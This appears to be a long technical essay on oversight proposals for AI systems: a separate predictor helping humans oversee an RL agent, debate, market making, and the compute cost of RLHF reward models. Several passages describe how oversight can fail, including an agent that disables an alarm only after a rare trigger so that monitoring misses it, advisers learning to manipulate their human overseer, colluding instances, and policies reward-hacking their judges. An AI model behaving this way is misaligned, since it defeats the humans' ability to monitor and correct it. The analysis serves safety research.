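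However, M can reduce prediction error without giving H any understanding. If M outputs "π will now isolate router 12", H can repeat this and predict π as well as M does while learning nothing about π's reasons. A model that can simulate π is still useful for oversight, because H can ask it what π would do if the monitoring system went offline. Relaxed adversarial training requires this kind of question. But training has tested M's answers only in situations that π actually encountered.

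Rare behaviour is a particular problem because prediction error is averaged over steps. Suppose π switches off an alarm in one step out of 10,000, always after a particular trigger. A predictor that knows how often this happens but doesn't know the trigger is uncertain by only about 0.0015 bits per step, on average. Learning the trigger would remove this uncertainty, but learning to predict one fair coin toss per step would reduce the error nearly 700 times as much. Training will therefore almost entirely improve M's predictions of π's everyday behaviour. If the trigger never occurs in training, learning about it doesn't reduce M's error, and a loyal π produces exactly the same prediction error as a π that is waiting for its chance.

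The developer's records also miss some facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. If a plan involves tampering with the cameras, the model may correctly predict pictures of happy people while "knowing" that the people are in danger. Similarly, π could stop an alarm on the network from ringing while the attack continues. If the developer records only π's commands and the alarm, H can predict both perfectly without M ever mentioning the attack. M may even have inferred that the attack is continuing, but the prediction loss does not train it to report this.

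A developer could reduce this problem by recording more, or by occasionally running a thorough investigation of the network and having H predict the result. These measures help with facts that somebody can eventually check, but they don't help much with an intention that π hasn't acted on.

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much a separate predictor misses. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it would continue a sequence with an odd or an even number. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On datasets that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. They also ruled out a shortage of training examples as the reason GPT-4o did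 worse.

This is close to a direct test of whether training on behaviour can replace being the same model, and the separate model did worse. But the questions were very simple, and neither model could reason in writing before it answered. H and M would have more time, as well as transparency tools. Llama's self-knowledge was also limited. The models struggled to predict themselves on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and an agent's behaviour over a day on a network is closer to a long output than to a single number.

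The choice of training questions also matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would have changed their own response. The models became much better at this, even on prompts from a new source and in tests with planted hints. Earlier methods had improved predictions only in settings much like those used in training. This suggests improving Hubinger's loss by also having H predict how π's behaviour would change in a different situation, in addition to what π does next. But these models were predicting their own behaviour, and M would have to predict another model's.

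How similar the two models are may matter more than whether they are identical. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study that found models are better at predicting models that resemble them, with no additional advantage for predicting themselves. The paper's own interpretation is that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned abstractions. On either view, a developer could probably make M better at predicting π by building both from the same pretrained base, though M may then share π's blind spots. Hubinger calls M a "totally different model" from π but doesn't say whether they could share a base.

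Letting M read π's written reasoning might also help, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggests that some of the advantage of self-explanations may come from a model's access to its own reasoning trace. But the Gemma 3 models, the only ones in the comparison that don't produce such a trace, also had a significant advantage when explaining themselves, so M would probably still lack something that π has.

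### Whether a developer can afford the second run

Hubinger argues that the proposal could be much more competitive than other forms of amplification because the developer can train π by RL with "minimal restrictions". But it could also be much less competitive, because the developer has to train M at the same time, and π may be hard for M to predict.

Kokotajlo distinguishes *resource-competitiveness* from *date-competitiveness*. A safe system is resource-competitive if it costs about as much as an unsafe one, and date-competitive if it is ready at about the same time. Training M alongside π on additional chips costs money, but it causes a delay only if π has to wait until M understands it. A rich developer with a small lead might therefore accept two parallel runs but refuse to pause the agent.

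π is also not entirely unrestricted, because it still has to satisfy an overseer that may not understand it. If Amp(M) responds to uncertainty with caution, it will penalise π for strategies that are merely unfamiliar, and the developer will lose much of the expected benefit of unrestricted RL. If Amp(M) instead approves strategies it is unsure about, training takes few resources but the oversight is weak. A better M eases this conflict but takes more resources to produce.

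To argue that the second run is affordable, Hubinger compares it to *model distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a finished teacher. Developers already did this routinely in 2020. But he adds that as the developer shifts weight towards the imitation loss, it matters more whether predicting π helps M imitate the human tree, which depends on the environment.

The comparison is too favourable in other ways. An ordinary student only has to copy the teacher's outputs, while M has to help a person predict both the teacher and the teacher's surroundings. Every training example therefore needs a prediction from H, or from a model that stands in for H, as in the 2018 experiments. An ordinary student can also miss a few rare cases and still be useful, but those cases may be the ones that matter in oversight.

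The largest difference is that π keeps changing. If distilling the finished π once would cost a fraction d of what it cost to train π, M has to catch up at K points during training, and each catch-up after the first costs a fraction u of a full distillation, then the second run costs

d × [1 + (K − 1)u]

times as much as the first. To take some invented numbers, let d be 10% and K be 20. If every catch-up is as expensive as starting again (u = 1), M costs twice as much to train as π. If M can reuse most of what it has learned and u is 10%, the figure falls to 29%. Hubinger gives no estimate of either fraction. Gradual changes in π would favour the cheaper case, while a sudden new strategy could require a great deal of fresh learning just when oversight is most important.

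Binder and colleagues' results suggest that a self-predicting model avoids some of this expense. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no new examples of self-prediction. The model's predictions followed its new behaviour rather than its old. A separate M does not update when π changes, and its training data also goes out of date. Karvonen and colleagues ran 5 to 15 experiments on a model in each investigation, which cost $1 to $2 with their usual investigator, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. This is cheap for one version of a model, but a developer may want thousands of investigations and would have to repeat many of them whenever π changed substantially.

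The developer could wait until π is finished and then train M once. Training M would take the least compute this way, and the process would be most like ordinary distillation. But Amp(M) couldn't have overseen π during training, and M might be learning from an agent that was already deceptive.

Christiano was more optimistic about joint training. Kokotajlo had asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, would have been nearly as good if it had also learned to answer questions. Christiano split this into two questions. The first was whether a policy that both plays the game and answers questions could be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He thought this reasonably likely, because the policy would have to answer only questions about things it "already knows". The second was whether joint training could find such a policy in only slightly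 more time, and he answered "probably yes".

These estimates apply best to a single network that does both jobs, since the question-answering part can use what the playing part has already learned. A separate M has to learn this first. A developer could compromise by letting π and M share most of their weights, but the RL reward would then shape M as well, and avoiding that was one of the main reasons for having two models.

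Performance is also uncertain. The developer has to train π in full but keeps only the skills that M can reproduce. If training ends in pure imitation, M approaches the human tree, and a tactic that no team of people could follow may be lost when π is discarded. The scheme is most attractive where RL discovers things that people can use once they have heard an explanation, such as a new way of organising a network's defences. It is less attractive for skills that depend on speed or on a feel for the task that nobody can put into words.

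### Rewarding the question-answerer instead

The proposal just before this one in Hubinger's paper, *amplification with an auxiliary RL objective*, does not use π. M imitates Amp(M) and reduces the probability of catastrophe as usual, but it also receives a reward when Amp(M) does well in an environment. On the network, H would operate the defences with M's advice, and M would receive a reward for every hour the servers stayed up.

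This restores the amplification property, because the model that acquires the skills is also the one that H consults during oversight. The developer trains only one model, although running the environment still takes resources. Hubinger expects M to learn more with the reward than from imitation alone, and expects imitation to help because it gives M feedback more often than the environment does. As in the two-model scheme, the developer can reduce the influence of the reward to zero by the end of training. The RL phase is then worthwhile only if success in the environment correlates closely with imitating the human tree well. Alternatively, the developer can let M optimize for the reward as long as its answers stay within a fixed distance of the tree's.

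The drawback is that M is now rewarded for what happens over a whole day, which pushes it away from myopia and makes myopia harder to verify. M also gets its reward by changing what H does. This could make M more transparent, since it has to learn to present information in a way that a person can act on, but it could also teach M to trick H.

A reader of Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) objected that the reward and the imitation loss can conflict. Suppose a model M advises a human H on a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which H should play each move a third of the time. H dislikes paper, and plays rock instead on a third of the occasions when M recommends it. To get H to play each move equally often, M should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The reward favors this skewed advice, while the imitation loss trains M to match Amp(M), which is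 H acting with M's help and plays each move equally often. This manipulation is harmless, and even helpful, but M has learned to choose its advice for its effect on H. Hubinger wasn't very worried, because he mostly wanted the process to end in imitation, where he expected M and Amp(M) to behave almost identically.

The post proposes debate as the environment. Two copies of Amp(M) take turns arguing about a question, and each can use transparency tools to inspect how the other produced its arguments. After every argument, Amp(M) decides whether the answer is good enough. If not, the debate continues. At the end, Amp(M) judges whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful. M learns from winning and losing, from imitating Amp(M), and from the usual oversight penalty. If every debate stops after one argument, the method is ordinary imitative amplification, so debates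 run longer only where imitation is doing badly.

Google DeepMind's alignment researchers have since trained models on a debate reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a debater called Alice proposes a solution and another, Bob, attacks it as strongly as possible. Bob may lie, and the researchers count this as correct operation because they care only whether Alice's first answer is aligned and correct. Lying would be a problem in Hubinger's version, because the same M that learns to win arguments from either side is also the one H relies on to assess whether M is safe.

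## A separate adversary and an independent overseer: AI safety via market making

A developer could train one model to win debates and another to advise H, instead of having M do both. In 2019, Hubinger considered a similar split, in which a separate adversary would look for situations where M would misbehave, so that M wouldn't have to help search for its own faults.

### Vouching for the adversary

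*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests training a separate adversary for a single job by rewarding it directly for finding the descriptions that lead to the highest penalties. This might teach it faster than amplification alone would. The adversary also has no reason to hide M's goals, but it may acquire goals of its own. If it wanted M to pass inspection, it could report only harmless descriptions, which H might mistake for evidence that M is safe. The developer therefore needs another system to guarantee that the adversary is acceptable, and must then ask whether that system is acceptable too.

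Hubinger's partial answer is to make the adversary's job so narrow that its data isn't rich enough to teach it complex deception. For example, the adversary could be a theorem prover that only derives M's misbehaviour from a set of assumptions and is rewarded according to which assumptions it chooses. A simple program can check that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are realistic. A narrow prover would probably also miss some of the most worrying cases. To predict that M will misbehave after a certain date, an adversary needs to know something about M's situation, and the more it knows, the richer its data becomes.

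A separate adversary may not have to be as big as its target. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This is encouraging for training a separate adversary but discouraging for relying on a separate overseer, because a model in training may find similar weaknesses in its judge. FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk that a trained system exploits its AI helpers as "high" for learned reward models and debate, and "medium" for imitative amplification, where M may know its own weaknesses very well but gains little from exploiting them.

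### Three rounds of market making

In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), the model, M, predicts what the human, H, will believe about a question when the arguments are over. The adversary, Adv, looks for the argument that will move H as far as possible from that prediction. M reads the argument and predicts again, and the two continue until M's predictions stop changing or the developer ends the process.

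Suppose the question is whether a company's network will be safe if the company keeps an old router. M predicts what probability H will finally give to "yes". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Round | M's prediction | Adv's argument | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | The manufacturer stopped issuing security updates last year | 40 points (70 to 30) |
| 2 | 30% | The router connects only the printers, which can't reach the servers | 50 points (30 to 80) |
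| 3 | 80% | An intruder could still read what people print | 2 points (80 to 78) |

H then reads all three arguments and settles on 78%. Adv's reward for each argument is the distance between M's predictions before and after it. For the third argument, H's final estimate replaces the prediction after it. M's loss depends on how far each of its predictions was from 78%. Its worst prediction, in round 2, was 48 points too low because M hadn't accounted for the point about the printers. After enough questions, M should learn to allow for arguments that nobody has made yet and start near 78%, which would leave Adv with almost no reward.

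The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. M sets a price and Adv is a trader who profits by moving it, so a stable price suggests that no remaining argument would change H's mind. The developer keeps M and discards Adv, because Adv's objective shifts every time M improves and Adv probably won't be much use for anything else. M can handle questions beyond yes-or-no ones by predicting the text H would write as a final answer.

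Adv has to be myopic for this to work, meaning that its objective covers only the effect of its next argument. If it planned ahead, it could hold back a second objection to the router, wait for M's prediction to recover, and then use the objection to lower the prediction again and earn a second reward.

A stable prediction can also be wrong. A reader of the post imagined a first argument so manipulative that H stops reading, and then nothing Adv writes can change H's mind. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might convince people even after they have heard every possible reply.

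Another weakness is that Adv is rewarded even when it moves M in the wrong direction. In the example above, its first argument earned 40 points for moving M from 70% to 30%, although H ended at 78%. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) generalise market making by rewarding each argument for how much it improved H's decision, judged at the end with all the arguments in view. If H's estimates had matched M's predictions, the logarithmic score from their forecasting example would give the first argument about −0.47 and the second about +0.49.

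All the arguments in their scheme come from instances of one model with the same knowledge. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that a fixed number of instances might collude, since one can gain without another losing. They therefore want there always to be a chance that another instance will join and expose the others. The scheme can still suppress the truth when it is expensive to defend. If a correct argument has a cheap rebuttal, and answering that rebuttal costs 100, no instance makes the argument in the first place.

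### Who oversees whom

Hubinger also attaches a snapshot of Adv to each argument Adv writes. A later version of Adv can question the snapshot or inspect its internal workings. If this exposes a lie, M's prediction moves and Adv earns a reward. This gives Adv an incentive to expose its own earlier lies, but it does nothing to make M, the model people will use, safe. The proposal therefore adds a penalty based on relaxed adversarial training to both models' losses, with Amp(M) as the overseer.

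| Model | Overseer | Relation to overseer | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv | H with M's help | A separate model helps H | Developer discards it |
| M | H with M's help | M helps H inspect M | Developer deploys it |

The amplification property holds for M but not for Adv. The two-model scheme with the agent π was arranged the same way, but π's task required planning ahead. Adv's task doesn't, so Amp(M) can check both M and Adv for myopia.

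Hubinger calls the independent overseer "very nice" compared with debaters that have only each other, but points out that the developer then has to train an additional model safely. He cares more about how short-sighted the models can be, because a developer could add a separate overseer to debate as well. A debater has to plan several steps ahead within a debate, so its overseer must work out whether the planning extends into the next debate. Adv's overseer only has to detect whether Adv is planning over several steps at all, which Hubinger thinks is considerably easier.

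Market making doesn't solve the problem of verifying the overseer. Amp(M) checks Adv, but it also has to check M, so the approach still depends on M's ability to help inspect itself. Only Adv has an independent overseer, and the developer discards Adv.

The overseer is also not fully independent of Adv. To help H with inspections, M has to train on questions about oversight, and Adv supplies the arguments in that training, so Adv would be arguing about its own safety. A myopic Adv has no incentive to protect itself, but the inspections are meant to catch an Adv that isn't myopic.

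Hubinger expects that a developer could train both M and Adv by fine-tuning language models. If both started from the same base model, Adv would be a fork and might share many of M's blind spots.

### Debate between copies

Debate needs only one model, which can play both sides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed a game in which two agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by self-play. In an initial experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

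Two copies are evenly matched, which helps, but they also have the same gaps in their knowledge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into claims so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know that one of the claims is false. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving the players different jobs. Alice breaks the problem into claims, and Bob only assigns them probabilities. Alice then has to pick one of Bob's probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither player can find the flaw in a bad argument, Bob wins. Bob's job is much like M's in market making, and Alice's is like Adv's.

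Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average while using a comparable amount of computation. However, Alice can lose with a correct argument if its conclusion is too sensitive to the exact probabilities. The paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

They conclude that asymmetric debates are valuable, but different jobs don't require different models. In their proof, they fix Alice's strategy and then build Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. In theory, a developer can therefore make a good enough opponent for a model from that same model, which weakens the case for training a separate one.

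### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Hubinger's post that market making would be less competitive than debate. A debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, while in market making H has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone.

His example was adding up a list of, say, 1,024 numbers when each argument can combine only two. In a debate, one side claims that the halves add up to 2,400 and 2,600, and the other disputes one of them. They keep splitting the disputed part, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, H has no reason to believe Adv's claim about half the list, so Adv needs about a thousand arguments. A developer can keep the exchanges short and get a less useful M, or make them long and pay more for training.

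Hubinger replied that Adv could use M's own predictions in its argument. The argument would be that M predicts 2,400 for the first half of the list and 2,600 for the second, so the total is 5,000. H would only have to check the addition. H can check M's answers for single numbers directly. Once M is right about those, it has to be right about pairs, then groups of four, and so on up to the whole list. A fully trained M would give the correct total immediately.

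This works for sums, but Shah raised a strong objection. H now has to trust M on questions that H can't check, and many of M's answers are wrong early in training. Adv could cite those answers, and H's feedback would then treat them as correct. Two wrong answers can even support each other: 8 − 5 = 2 because M says that 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 because M says that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger agreed that H has to break questions into smaller ones, and noted that amplification has the same requirement. Most practical questions, such as whether to keep the router, don't break down into simpler ones in any obvious way. Letting Adv cite M's answers also makes them evidence in M's own training, which gives up some of the benefit of having a separate adversary.

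Shah's second example shows how M could fail even when it has the correct answer. Suppose 100 coins have landed with 70 heads, and H can look at only one coin at a time and has time for ten. H counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the other coins are heads. If Adv reveals ten coins at random, about seven will be heads, and H's final estimate will be about 7 + 45 = 52. M has access to every coin, but it learns to answer 52 because it is trained to predict H. Training gives Adv no incentive to correct this, because every coin it reveals moves H's estimate by half a head, and it would get no reward if M gave the true answer from the start.

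Hubinger answered that an Adv that considers how its own strategy affects M's predictions isn't myopic in the sense he intends. When Shah asked how anyone would train the right kind of Adv, Hubinger suggested relaxed adversarial training and inspecting snapshots, but admitted that nobody knew whether they would work. The overseer is therefore needed for more than catching dangerous models, since market making may not settle on the right answers without it.

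In a follow-up, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger asked how hard a problem each method could solve if training were perfect and H could do any calculation of reasonable length. Debate could solve problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Market making could solve those that take up to exponential time, a class at least as large. But *Weak HCH accesses EXP* soon extended the result to amplification, so the result gives no reason to prefer market making to self-oversight. A commenter also objected that nobody can build the perfect models the proofs assume. Shah thought such results were still useful as a guide, but they don't address his worry about what happens before M is reliable.

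### Market making with language models

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version with open-weight language models, without the reinforcement learning. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also prompting existing models instead of training them. The same model played both M and Adv. M gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and Adv wrote one sentence intended to move the probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if M's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

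They tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared the accuracy of M's first and final judgments. The table gives the average gain for each family of models, in percent.

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
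| Llama | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and fell in the other 22. Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, comes mostly from the 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17%, while the other three averaged about 1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got worse on four of the five question sets. Gho and colleagues found that mid-sized models tended to gain most, and suggest that larger ones had less room to improve. They also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

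It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from Adv. M judged each question up to ten times, and the baseline was its first attempt, so some of the gain may have come from the repeated attempts. The stopping rule is also loose. It treats probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 as settled, even though they fall on both sides of 0.5.

The experiment provides even less evidence about independent oversight. M gave its own opinion instead of predicting a human's, so a single model played M, Adv and, in effect, H. Nobody inspected either role for deception or trained Adv to become more persuasive. In the sample prompt, Adv was even told not to make up information. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when a player acts in bad faith.

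## The separate reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what it costs

None of the proposals so far included a cost estimate. But developers have years of experience with one kind of separate overseer, the reward model in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A reward model learns from human rankings to score outputs, and developers then use these scores to train the policy. It is much cruder than Amp(M) because it never inspects the policy's internals, but its cost is easy to work out.

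### From rankings to rewards

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard historical example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors to teach it to follow instructions.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
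2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. OpenAI froze the reward model. The policy then answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model outputs a single number, r, for each answer. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

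1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices, so rankings are an efficient use of the contractors' time.

Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings had been left out of training. The models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model was therefore nearly as good as another contractor at predicting a contractor's preference, and it could score every answer the policy produced.

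OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. The reward model and the 6-billion-parameter policy were forks of the same GPT-3 model. The other two policies came from different pretraining runs than the reward model, but this required no extra pretraining because OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 in several sizes. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the rankings better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more compute. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward model produced equally strong policies.

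The whole procedure took little compute compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest policy on the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Together that is 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. People nonetheless preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

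### Six operations to train, two to run

A simple rule gives the cost of any overseer. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation again. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore estimates

running ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

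training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the research group calculates training compute, uses the same rule. The rule leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts this part at typically less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. The omission matters more for very long texts.

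Ouyang and colleagues don't report how much compute they used to train the reward model, but the rule gives an upper bound. If all 33,000 prompts had nine answers, and every prompt and every answer had the maximum length of about 1,000 tokens, the training data would total about 600 million tokens. Training a model with 6 billion parameters on that much data takes about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day, less than 0.01% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

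Now take a larger policy, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. Its pretraining costs

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a fork of it on 1 billion tokens adds 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.007%. Pretraining an independent overseer of the same size on as much text adds another 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 100%, and the developer still has to fine-tune it as a judge. Since the models are the same size, the difference in compute comes from the number of tokens.

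A separate overseer doubles the cost of training only if it is new, full-sized and independently pretrained. A fork would add only 0.7% even if it needed 100 times as much fine-tuning. An independent overseer with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on the same amount of text, would add 10%. A developer who can download a suitable finished model pays for neither pretraining run.

A reward model finishes training before the policy's reinforcement learning begins, so it also avoids most of the overhead that worried Hubinger in the two-model scheme, where M had to keep learning about a changing agent.

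### Holding the weights and reading the answers

Training is only the first bill. The developer also has to keep the overseer's weights in memory and run it on the policy's outputs.

A frozen model needs relatively little memory. *HybridFlow* (2024), a paper on software for RLHF, points out that only a frozen model's parameters have to be stored. A model in training also needs room for the adjustments to its parameters and the optimiser's records of earlier adjustments, which usually take up several times as much space as the parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design for training a 70-billion-parameter policy on 72 chips, of which 32 generate answers, 32 train the policy and 8 do the scoring. The reward model also has 70 billion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up 70 gigabytes and occupies four chips. Making the policy its own judge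 would free at most those four, and the chips that generate answers would probably have to do the judging instead.

In standard RLHF, the reward model isn't even the only extra model. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts at least four in memory:

- the policy
- a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*
- the frozen reward model
- a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect and trains alongside the policy

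A developer who wants to use a frozen copy as the overseer may already have its weights loaded as the reference model. Similarly, a policy and its fork can share the base model's weights if both are LoRA add-ons to the same base.

Running the judge usually takes more compute than fine-tuning it. In reinforcement learning, the policy uses 2 operations per parameter per token to write an answer and 6 to train on it. A judge of the same size that reads the answer once uses another 2, which increases the compute for this stage by a quarter. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter fork took 6 operations per parameter for each of its 1 billion training tokens, so running it has used as much compute as fine-tuning it once it has read 3 billion tokens of answers. An independently pretrained overseer would have to read 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

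The table applies this to a reinforcement learning run in which the 70-billion-parameter policy writes 10 billion tokens. Percentages are of the policy's pretraining compute.

| Overseer, 70 billion parameters | Training it | Judging | Extra weights, one byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | None | 0.02% | None |
| Frozen copy | None | 0.02% | 70 GB, or none if it is also the reference model |
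| Fork | 0.007% | 0.02% | 70 GB |
| Independently pretrained | 100% | 0.02% | 70 GB |

The judging column is the same in every row because a model needs as much compute to read its own answers as another model of its size would. Using one model saves the developer a second training run and a second set of weights, but this saving is small when the alternative is a fork.

The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to how long training takes. A policy writes one token after another, while a reward model can process a finished answer in a single pass. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generating answers takes more than 68% of the time in RLHF, so a judge that only reads adds little delay. But *G-Core* (2025) notes that a reward model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score, which can improve both its accuracy and the policy it trains. A judge that writes as many tokens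 as it reads needs twice the operations of one that only reads, and it adds a second slow round of writing. The same is true of a model that reasons about its own answers.

The only way to avoid the overhead of a judge model is to score outputs without one. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which rules computed the reward. In the first stage, scoring took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over 150 training steps. Rule-based rewards work where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, where they are now standard.

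The compute used for judging matters more as developers use more of it for reinforcement learning, which now sometimes takes as much compute as pretraining or more. If pretraining and reinforcement learning took equal compute for our 70-billion-parameter policy, a judge of the same size that read every answer once would add 25% of the pretraining compute, whichever model did the judging. Fine-tuning a fork would still add 0.007%. Pretraining an independent overseer would increase the total compute, including judging, by about 44% instead of nearly doubling it.

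### Judges larger than the policy

The overseer can be a different size from the policy. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model was much smaller than its largest policy but more than four times the size of its smallest. By the same arithmetic, running the reward model on the answers added less than 1% to the compute for the largest policy's reinforcement learning and more than doubled it for the smallest.

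The gap can now be much wider. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy using a 32-billion-parameter judge from NVIDIA. The policy needs about 14 billion operations to write and learn from each token, and the judge needs 64 billion to read it, so judging uses more than four-fifths of the compute. Having the policy judge itself would save nearly all of the judging compute, but the judge would be a nineteenth of the size.

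After training with PPO, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 2.8% to 7.5%. With Cheng and colleagues' own training method, it reached 8.1%. This was a side experiment in a paper mostly about mathematics, where rules supplied the rewards. The researchers used a judge much bigger than the policy and didn't try a smaller one, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge that big is necessary.

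In the same paper's mathematics experiments, training the small policy took 233 GPU-hours with PPO and 118 with DAPO, a similar method. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's critic, a second model that keeps learning throughout training. The rule predicts a difference of about this size, because a critic as large as the policy processes every answer and then trains on it, at 8 operations per parameter per token. An overseer that trained on every answer would probably need about as much compute as the critic, which is a strong reason to freeze it.

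### When the policy changes and the judge doesn't

A frozen reward model has learned from answers that earlier models wrote. Most of the answers in OpenAI's rankings came from policies that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning, so the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from those answers. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "competence mismatch", because the policy improves while the reward model stays the same.

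OpenAI's partial solution was to keep the policy close to where it started. The policy's actual reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β was 0.02. If training had made an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the policy lost about 0.14 points for giving it. This discourages strange answers that happen to score well, but it also discourages good answers that the reference model would hardly ever have given. A stronger penalty makes the reward model safer to use and leaves the policy less room to improve.

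The other obvious solution is to update the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can collect new rankings of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model on them, and repeat. Twenty rounds of fine-tuning our 70-billion-parameter fork would take only 0.13% as much compute as pretraining. Updating an independently pretrained overseer takes no more compute than updating the fork, because the overseer is pretrained only once. The slow and expensive part is getting people to rank thousands of new answers each round.

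### Adding penalties during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. The method, Dynalize, adds two more overseers. One looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage, and the other checks the policy's answers for them.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns in answers that scored above the average for their prompt.
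2. If it finds one in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a description of the pattern. A further check throws out descriptions that repeat an existing penalty.
3. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the current list.
4. The policy's reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. A penalty stays on the list until none of the answers sampled in a step triggers it.

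This division of labour reduces the compute needed. GLM 5.2 reads only 1.25% of the 512 answers the policy writes per step, and it runs in the background while training continues. The judge has to read all 512, but it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the compute it needs. The developer still has to hold all 35 billion in memory.

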